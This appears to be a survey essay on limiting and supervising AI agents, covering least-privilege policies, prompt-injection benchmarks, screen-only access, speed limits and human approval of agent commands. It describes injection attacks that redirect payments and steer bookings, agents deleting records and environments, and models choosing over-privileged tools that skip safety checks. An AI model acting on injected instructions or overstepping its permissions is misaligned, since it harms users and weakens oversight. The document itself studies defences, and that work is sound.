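When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies, Progent's leakage was 0.103 if the policy could change and 0.161 if it could not. On average, the changing policy allowed 90.2% of a task's necessary calls and the fixed one allowed 88.8%, so the lower leakage didn't come from blocking more necessary calls. Letting the policy change did make Progent less consistent. It allowed 16 legitimate calls at one stage of a task but refused them at another, though both stages belonged to accepted ways of doing the task.

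Circumstances can also change while an agent works. Zhou and Zhang mention that a recipient's contact details may change, or someone may withdraw approval, while a message is waiting to go out. If an agent sends a message and receives no confirmation, trying again may send it twice. A limit that the system checks only at the start of the task can't deal with either case.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

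Much simpler limits also stop many attacks. AgentDojo includes a tool filter: before the agent starts, a model reads the request and removes the tools that don't seem relevant. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's results for 76 tasks with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The filter reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 6.5%. Without an attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A program that tries to detect malicious instructions let 7.9% of attacks succeed, but task completion fell to 42.1%.

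However, a tool filter can't block an attack that uses the same tool as the user's task. In one AgentDojo task, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the user asks the agent to adjust the monthly payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The attacker's text is an instruction to redirect the user's regular Spotify payment. Both changes use the same tool, so removing it to stop the attack would also make the task impossible. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a perfect list of tool names would leave 99 of 609 attacks possible, while a perfect list of tools and arguments would leave one.

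Real systems fall between these. Progent, scored once per call, left 34 of the attacks possible. In the rent task, it let the agent change the payment to 1,200 but would also have let the agent change it to zero.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the ordinary tasks without attacks to see how much work each defence prevented. Besides Progent, they tested three research systems. Permission Assistant has a model judge each call separately. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts its use accordingly. AC4A has a model write one fixed policy per task. In the table, Claude Sonnet 5 writes the policies or judges the calls. The last column counts refusals among 1,432 calls that were legitimate for their tasks, though some were unnecessary.

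| System | Leakage | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Legitimate calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 85.6% | 74.2% | 8.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 86.6% | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 22.7% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 85.6% | 50.5% | 30.9% |

Progent and AC4A left agents with similar amounts of permission, but AC4A lowered the task completion rate by 35 percentage points, while Progent did not lower it. A badly fitted limit can therefore prevent an agent from completing many tasks without making it any safer.

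Progent also refused more legitimate calls than Permission Assistant but lost fewer tasks. A refusal matters much more when the rest of the task depends on that step than when the agent can finish another way. The results also depend on which model writes the policy. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the policies, task completion fell to 82.5% with Progent and 39.2% with AC4A.

These attacks date from 2024, and some newer models resist them unaided. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran AgentDojo's banking attack on two 2026 models, using 20 task-attack pairs per model. No attack succeeded, even without a defence. Adding a strict list of approved actions had no measurable benefit on this test, and it cut completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

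That is a fair argument against a strict list when a resistant model faces a familiar attack. But the two models attempted some of the attacker's calls, and the list blocked seven of them. Other attacks still work much better, including the one Mellafe Zuvic tried on flagship models. Resistance to known attacks is also weak evidence that a model will resist new ones, while the policy blocks a forbidden call however convincing the attacker's text is.

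Limiting an agent to the permissions its task needs can't stop an attack whose goal the task allows. Shi and colleagues left two of AgentDojo's travel attacks out of their tests for this reason. In both, planted text persuades the agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another, and an agent that books hotels must have permission to book either.

### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

An agent may use more powerful tools than its task needs even when nobody is attacking it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three were ordinary, and three had wider powers or skipped safety checks. In one task, the agent had to record that an employee had a new manager. It could use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, write directly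 to the employee database, or use master credentials to update every directory in the company.

The researchers made the ordinary tools fail at first with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. They counted a choice as excessive if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

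The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 tasks after two had failed. The errors had nothing to do with permissions, so more permission would not have fixed them.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce excessive tool use. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, both became much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but excessive tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes some sense, since a request such as updating an employee's manager is harmless and gives the model no reason to refuse. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing excessive tool use in Qwen3-8B to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

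*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler remedy on the same tasks. Each tool's description was given a label that said whether the tool could read, write or administer and rated its power from 1 to 10. In the model that benefited most, the labels halved the rate of choosing tools with more privilege than the task needed, a fall of 19.3 percentage points. Control labels giving each tool's typical response time did not help.

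On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. The agent tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although a second attempt at any ordinary tool would have worked. The labels were more effective when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

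So even a well-informed agent often uses permissions it doesn't need, and the surest way to prevent this is to withhold them. But if an ordinary tool is truly broken, an agent without those permissions has to stop and ask. These simulations can't measure how often that would happen, because their ordinary tools always recovered.

### Rules written by users

Someone has to decide an agent's limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) arranges existing systems by how much control users have, from systems that set their rules without user input to systems that enforce exactly the rules the user wrote. One might expect people to be safest when they write their own rules.

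Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the day's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

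One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed routine actions and asked the participant about the rest. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unnecessary actions, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for people who approved every action and 53.9% for those who had the model's help. After adjustment, the gap between rule-writers and people who approved every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rule-writers and the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

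Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent tried to act. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked 31 actions, but participants wrote only 16 such rules.

It isn't clear why people with rules were more willing to approve. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with anything serious. Recruitment may also explain some of the difference, because Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later added participants only to the group with rules. An action outside the task can also be welcome. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would count as good service.

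Participants who wrote rules were interrupted less, answering an average of 10.9 questions compared with 18 for people who approved everything. But once the time spent writing rules is counted, they saved only about 13 seconds over the session, which could be due to chance. They might save more time over weeks of use, since people write the rules once.

A system can enforce a rule such as "never delete anything" only if it can identify which tools delete things. Yan built a program in which Claude Sonnet 5 classified tools from their names and descriptions. In tests, the program failed to block 14% of the tools a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan did not test tools with misleading descriptions.

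Yan's results suggest limiting what users have to decide. A person who asks for a summary of invoices has implied that the agent shouldn't pay them, and a system like Progent can turn that request into a rule. The user then has to make a decision only if the agent needs more permissions.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Limits on single calls can miss harm that comes from a combination, such as reading the customer list and then emailing it outside the firm. Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) is a simple limit on such combinations. It concerns three properties an agent may have:

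- it processes material that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in one session. If its task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. The reasoning is that an attacker who uses prompt injection to steal or damage something valuable needs a way in, something worth reaching and a way to act on it.

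Under the Rule of Two, the clerk's agent could read emailed invoices and look at the company's accounts as long as it couldn't make payments or send messages. The rent task is routine, but it would need supervision because the landlord's notice comes from outside, the bank account is sensitive and the agent has to change a payment. With Progent, the agent might be able to do the task alone if the allowed arguments were narrow enough. The Rule of Two is easier to apply because nobody has to predict the right amount or recipient, but it requires supervision more often.

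The rule is also meant to stop attackers, but an agent can do serious damage without an attacker. The mail-order firm's agent that deleted 40,000 records read only the firm's own database. So far as anyone has reported, no attacker was involved when Amazon's Kiro deleted the environment it was working on. Both agents had only two of the rule's three properties, access to sensitive systems and the power to change them.

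Dividing the work between agents can hide a dangerous combination. Suppose one agent reads incoming email and writes notes, and another reads the notes and makes payments. If the company treats the notes as trusted internal documents, each agent seems to satisfy the rule, but the first agent can copy an attacker's instruction from an email into the notes, and the second can follow it and make a payment.

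*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes a way to find such connections before the agents start work. It links two agents if they can message each other or if one can write something the other reads, provided their combined permissions span sensitive enough parts of the organisation. It then counts every action an agent could reach through these links as part of that agent's potential influence. The analysis also identifies agents that can't open confidential files but can approve someone else's access to them. The links show only that influence is possible, and an organisation whose agents all share a chat channel would presumably find many links.

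Other systems watch for forbidden combinations of calls while the agent is working. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes one that keeps a record of each session and refuses any call that would complete such a combination. To test the worst case, the researchers inserted the attacker's call directly into the agent's work in 609 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and attacks. Eighteen attacks succeeded. In four of them, the system worked as designed, but nobody had put the combination on the forbidden list.

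No such list is likely to be complete, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Fifty tools form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Limiting the total of many small actions is also hard. An agent allowed to make payments of up to $100 can make a thousand of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviewed 89 sources and named limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access.

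### Advice and practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines least privilege as restricting access to the minimum necessary for assigned tasks, and applies this to programs acting for users, according to Wu and colleagues. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard, already recommends that an agent start with minimal permissions and request more when it needs them.

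Practice lags behind this principle. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found few documented systems that reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards. It also reports a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions rather than just look up information.

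In the largest measurement, Wu and colleagues collected skills from public marketplaces and had a program test 68,312 of them on tasks it generated. The program found that 6,590, or nearly 10%, took actions the task didn't authorise or need. Some of these skills may be malicious, while others probably just have instructions that are too broad. The program can also change a skill so that the excess actions run only when the user's task calls for them. In tests, this prevented 89% of the excess actions, and the agent could still complete every legitimate task.

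## Limiting agents to human screens and human speed

The mail-order firm's agent deleted 40,000 records in a minute through a software interface, while the employee had to open them one at a time on a screen. To prevent this without taking away the agent's permission to delete records, a firm could make the agent use the same screen as the employee or work at the employee's pace. These limits are independent, since an agent can work very quickly through a screen or very slowly through a software interface.

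### Two ways to operate a program

An agent that works through the screen receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. Software around the model carries out the action and takes another screenshot. An agent that bypasses the screen sends commands to the program's software interface, or writes and runs code.

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting the changes that one user had made to a project on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. An agent browsing the site logged in, found the project, opened its list of changes and began scrolling. Other people had made so many changes that the agent used up its 15 steps without finding any by that user and answered zero. An agent with access to GitLab's software interface needed three lines of code, which fetched the list and counted the entries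 with the user's name.

A third method falls between these two. Many programs supply a description of their buttons, menus and fields, originally for assistive technology such as screen readers, and an agent can use this description to press a button by name instead of by position. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a system that lets an agent choose among all three methods.

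### What a supervisor gains from the screen

A supervisor who can't program can still follow an agent's work on a familiar screen and take over if needed. If the agent stops halfway through a form, the supervisor can fill in the remaining fields, but few office workers could finish a half-run program.

Limiting an agent to the screen helps only if the supervisor is watching and can keep up. An agent that uses a screen doesn't have to pause after every click. Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94% of its desktop calls when Wang and colleagues gave it their system, and 58% of the calls in which it acted contained at least two actions. Some software also keeps the agent's work in the background to let the user keep using the computer, so the user may not see what the agent is doing.

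People can easily follow what an agent does on a screen, but programs have trouble checking it. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, can restrict payments to one account because the account number is part of the call. A mouse click contains only a position, so a checking program would have to work out from the screenshot what the button there does. What is at that position may also have changed since the last screenshot, for instance because a dialog box has opened. To prevent clicks on the wrong thing, Wang and colleagues compare the current window layout with the last screenshot just before each click, and block the click if the layout has changed.

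Direct access through code may be easier to check for a supervisor who reads code. Three lines of code that fetch a list and count names take less time to read than 15 screenshots, and the supervisor can read them before they run. Making an agent use a screen also does little to limit what it can reach, as IMDA noted. A software interface can offer far fewer actions, which is safer but prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

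### What it costs to allow only the screen

In 2024, an agent limited to web pages built for people completed far fewer tasks than one that could also call software interfaces. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. The agent completed 14.8% of tasks by browsing alone, 29.2% by calling software interfaces alone and 38.9% when it could do both.

The benefit of direct access depended on the website. On GitLab, which offered 988 documented types of request, the interface-calling agent completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 12.8% for the browsing agent. The copy of the discussion site Reddit offered only 18 types and had no request for voting on a post. When the researchers added 13 more, the interface-calling agent's success rate there rose from 9.4% to 18.9%.

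Some tasks needed both methods. In one, the agent had to delete the negative reviews of a pair of running shorts. The shop's programming interface had no request for deleting reviews, and finding the product by browsing took too many steps. The mixed agent found the product through the programming interface and then deleted the reviews in the browser.

Agents have since become much better at using screens. In *MCPWorld* (2025), a test of agents on computer tasks, screen-only agents did better than those that could only call tools, and agents that could do both did slightly better than either. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave screen-only and command-only agents the same 440 desktop tasks, and the best screen-only agent did best overall.

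Two other studies compared screen-only agents with mixed ones on versions of OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on the same 244 tasks with and without commands. Wang and colleagues compared their mixed system with the published screen-only result for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

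| Study | Model | Screen only | Direct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| *MCPWorld* | one set-up | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 (screen), GPT-5.5 (direct) | 59.1% | 48.2% | not tested |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | not tested | 68.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | not tested | 35.2% |

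Strong recent models complete almost as many tasks when they work only through the screen. GPT-5.5 solved just three more of the 244 tasks when it could also use commands. A small model trained to combine the two methods gained much more, rising from 23.4% to 40.2%, so larger models might also gain more with such training.

Command-only agents do poorly mostly because commands are missing or faulty. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failures of the best command-only agent and traced 94% of them to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. When they repaired the commands, the agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They treat this result as an upper limit because they used the tests' own success criteria to decide what to repair.

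Working through the screen takes longer and costs more. The best screen-only agent in that study averaged 456 seconds per task, and the best command-only agent averaged 188. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the cost per task was $28.43 with the screen alone and $22.67 with all three methods, although the software set-ups differed as well as the access.

These tasks are small, such as editing one presentation, and the difference would be much larger for bulk work. If an agent could delete a record through the mail-order firm's screen in two seconds, 40,000 deletions would take it 22 hours instead of one minute, though the employee would still take far longer.

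Given a choice, agents use both methods. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), commands made up 40.7% of that agent's actions on one version of OSWorld and 55.1% on the version with longer tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 without the screen, leaving it with code and the programs' descriptions of their buttons. It completed about as many of the original OSWorld tasks as before but needed 12% more steps. Having agents press buttons by name might be a reasonable compromise, because their work can still appear on the supervisor's screen and a checking program can identify each button before they press it.

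### AlphaStar and the problem of defining human speed

The most careful attempt to hold an AI system to human speed was for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build bases and direct armies without taking turns. A player who gives more commands per minute can win a battle with a weaker army. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind, beat the professional players TLO and MaNa by five games to none each.

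DeepMind had already limited AlphaStar's speed. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, AlphaStar averaged 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds to react. Many observers still thought it had won through superhuman speed and precision.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the games and largely agreed. In one game, MaNa averaged 615 actions per minute over his fastest five seconds, and AlphaStar averaged 495 over its fastest five. But MaNa reached that speed early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where nearly every action was a precise and useful command, so in effect it concentrated its allowance in the moments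 that decided games. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding about 450 useful actions per minute in combat, while AlphaStar exceeded 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions.

AlphaStar could also see everything within sight of its units at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. In a live game in January 2019, MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera. That version had only half as much training, so its defeat doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

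DeepMind then tightened the limits. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, write that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in such matches, so they set the limits in consultation with professional players and the game's maker, Blizzard. Every version now had to use a camera, and moving it counted as an action. A program between AlphaStar and the game allowed at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, so AlphaStar could not save up a large number of actions for one battle.

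The limit allowed AlphaStar up to 264 actions per minute, but the game counts actions differently. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), one action can include choosing a unit, an ability and a target, which the game may count as three, so the limit could allow a rate of up to 792 per minute over five seconds by the game's count. AlphaStar's average was well below this, at 183 to 211 effective actions per minute depending on which of the game's three factions it played, and its peak was 571 to 823. Human players averaged 165 to 205 and peaked at 873 to 4,166.

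Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions with different speed limits, in a simplified set-up, and compared their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength.

| Speed limit, compared with the one DeepMind chose | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1,145 |
| One quarter | 1,419 |
| Half | 1,536 |
| The same | 1,540 |
| Double | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the permitted speed barely weakened AlphaStar. By the usual Elo formula, a version at a quarter of the speed would win about a third of its games against the version with the chosen limit, and one at a tenth would win about 9%. Raising the limit also made AlphaStar weaker, possibly because it practised fast control of its units instead of learning varied strategies. The camera weakened it moderately. In a separate test against the game's strongest built-in opponent, AlphaStar won 87% of games with the camera and 96% without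 it.

Even with the new limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, so a system held to human speed can still play far better than most people. TLO, who had helped to set the limits, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. It could still do some things humans can't, such as select any set of units anywhere on the map, though Vinyals and colleagues say it didn't seem to exploit these abilities. A former semi-professional player, replying to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought the argument about action rates was misguided because skill at StarCraft largely consists of working out the right actions very quickly.

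DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed to make the contest fair, and nobody had to approve its moves, but a speed limit for an office agent raises some of the same problems. A limit on the daily average would let the agent do a day's work in one minute, so the limit should cover short periods too. It should count effects as well as commands, because otherwise one command that deletes 40,000 records would count as a single action.

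### How a speed limit reduces damage

A speed limit gives people time to notice a mistake. If an agent changes r records an hour and someone stops it d hours after its first mistake, it can damage at most r × d records. At the employee's pace of 240 records an hour, an agent stopped eight hours after its first mistake can damage up to 1,920 records.

Noticing an error sooner limits the damage in the same way as working more slowly. Suppose the firm had an automatic alarm that stopped the agent within five minutes when it began deleting new customers. The agent could then work 96 times as fast as the employee, at 384 records a minute, and still delete no more than 1,920 records. At that speed, it would finish the whole job in under two hours. With no alarm and nobody checking, an agent working at human speed would eventually make all 40,000 deletions.

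If its alarms work, a firm can often get as much protection from detecting mistakes sooner as from limiting agents to human speed, and at a much lower cost. A human-speed limit makes more sense as a temporary measure while the firm learns which mistakes its agent makes. It should apply to all of a user's agents combined.

### How much one person can review

A person can act much faster than another person can review those actions. Suppose an agent takes N actions an hour, a share p of them need review, and each review takes t minutes. The reviewer then needs N × p × t minutes for each hour of the agent's work. Since an hour has only 60 minutes,

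N ≤ 60 / (p × t)

If each review takes two minutes, one person can keep up with 30 actions an hour when every action needs review, and 600 when one in twenty does. Reviewing all 40,000 deletions would take 1,333 hours, or 167 working days, eight times as long as the employee would need to do them by hand. Reviewing one in twenty would take a little over eight working days.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume a reviewer who takes no breaks and always has another action to review. Real requests also arrive unevenly. If they come at random from many agents and each takes exactly two minutes to review, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of one minute when the reviewer is busy half the time, but nine minutes at 90% of the time. An agent that needs several approvals per task would then spend much of its time waiting.

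An organization can support more agent actions by reviewing a smaller share of them, spending less time on each review or adding reviewers. Reviewing a smaller share depends on choosing the right actions to review, since nobody will look at the rest before they take effect. Spending less time depends on how well people review when they hurry, which the formula doesn't include.

### A company that doubled its output

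*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that did all three. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged into the company's code. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

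Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use explains perhaps a 1.5-fold increase in each developer's output, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. More people also contributed, so the company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

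The share of the company's pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

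The share of changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly. This is fair evidence that a company can reduce human review of code without a sudden drop in quality. But a count of reversals misses undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it had many new projects and put no limit on spending on AI tools. The result also does not extend to actions such as payments, which are often harder to reverse than code changes.

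The formula can be used to estimate how many fewer pull requests the company would have handled under full human review. If the reviewers were already working at capacity in early 2025, and the company had kept the same share and the same time per review, 1.5 times as many reviewers could have handled only 1.5 times as many pull requests, about half of what the company actually handled. The reduction would have been smaller if the reviewers had time to spare.

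Some heavily automated work elsewhere also gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. For contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the study, the rate fell below 30%. However, colleagues reviewed only about half of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before such AI tools were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

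### When more work doesn't produce more results

If people are the bottleneck in finishing work, an agent's extra speed is less useful than it seems, so less is lost by slowing the agent down. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing code. Developers saved 40% more code changes when they used tools that suggest the next few words or lines. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, which are versions ready for people to use. The researchers also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

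Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so AI is a poor replacement for the human part of the work. If both kinds of effort count equally in the standard economic formula, increasing AI effort to 2.8 times its former level while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%.

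On these figures, a speed limit that removed the entire gain in coding activity would reduce developers' releases by about a quarter, from 130 to 100. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the 180% figure suggests. A milder limit might barely reduce releases if finished code is already waiting for people to review or test it. The study doesn't separate review from other human work, such as deciding what to build, so it can't show how much speeding up review would help.

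The bottleneck may also move as companies automate more of the work. The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its merged pull requests per engineer, partly by giving much of the reviewing to AI. A company that does this gains more from fast agents, so it loses more if it has to slow them to the speed at which people can check their work.

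## Whether people catch dangerous actions they are asked to approve

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may approve a dangerous action. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which stops an agent until a person allows or refuses its next action. An agent that must wait for this answer satisfies the checking reading of the rule, A ⊆ V, as long as the supervisor can understand and refuse the action. Several studies published in 2026 measured how often people refuse the actions they should.

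### What a person needs to know to answer

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The software around the model shows the user the command and waits for them to allow it, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask about such commands again.

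Products differ in how consistently they ask for approval. In tests for *How Agents Ask for Permission*, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the setting for that action was "Needs approval". ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the testers found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking.

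To judge an approval request well, a person has to know what the action will do, whether the task needs it and how bad a mistake would be. The text of a command may reveal none of this. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Players most often misjudged `npm run analyze`, which runs a script saved in the project. The command's effect depends on what the script contains, and in the game the script sent data to an outside address. The game showed the script in a log just above the prompt, but players approved the command 64.7% of the time.

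Sometimes the right answer depends on the user's own computer. Another command in the game displays a file of personal settings, which is harmless unless the programmer keeps passwords or access keys in it.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

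Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of its automated reviewer, a program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The company reported the two totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The remaining figures can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
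| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the automated reviewer alone.

People caught few of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, partly because they tended to miss the same ones. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If they had blocked 13.6% of the commands it allowed, they would have caught about 16 of them instead of six. Some commands were presumably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

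People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so the people who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

The study has several limits. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. That probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, unless they thought the evaluation was about speed. Anthropic also does not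 report how many harmless commands the automated reviewer would have blocked in this study, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

With this many testers, chance could account for only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way on their own work. Anthropic has some evidence from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and found production-level harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This supports the study's main finding, but users chose which mode to use and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

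### Why people do better in other studies

Players of Wauters's game made 409,000 decisions and caught about two thirds of the threats despite time pressure. They knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that displays saved login details.

The players also blocked many safe commands. For example, they refused 45% of requests to delete a folder of generated files, a routine step in building software. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

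In a game, a player who refuses safe commands only loses points. At work, if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a person who refused one safe command in ten would refuse about 100 safe commands for every dangerous one that came up. Few people would keep refusing that often for long, or want an agent that had to be supervised this way.

The people in Yan's experiment who had to decide on every action also did fairly well, refusing most of the unnecessary ones. Bad actions were again common. The prompts described each action in plain language. Of the 34 participants in this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport, 35% let it read private messages and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

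Yan's results also suggest that people's stated preferences don't reliably predict which actions they will approve. Some participants who wrote rules had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, but when such actions came up for approval, they allowed 24 of 56. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the rule-writers, who had the least protection.

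Anthropic's testers had no warning and each saw only one planted command, which is closer to ordinary work. The three studies differ in so many other ways that we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

### What people do at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were bad, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

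Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some of these commands run without approval, and many of the rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

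In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". But 77% said they check more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

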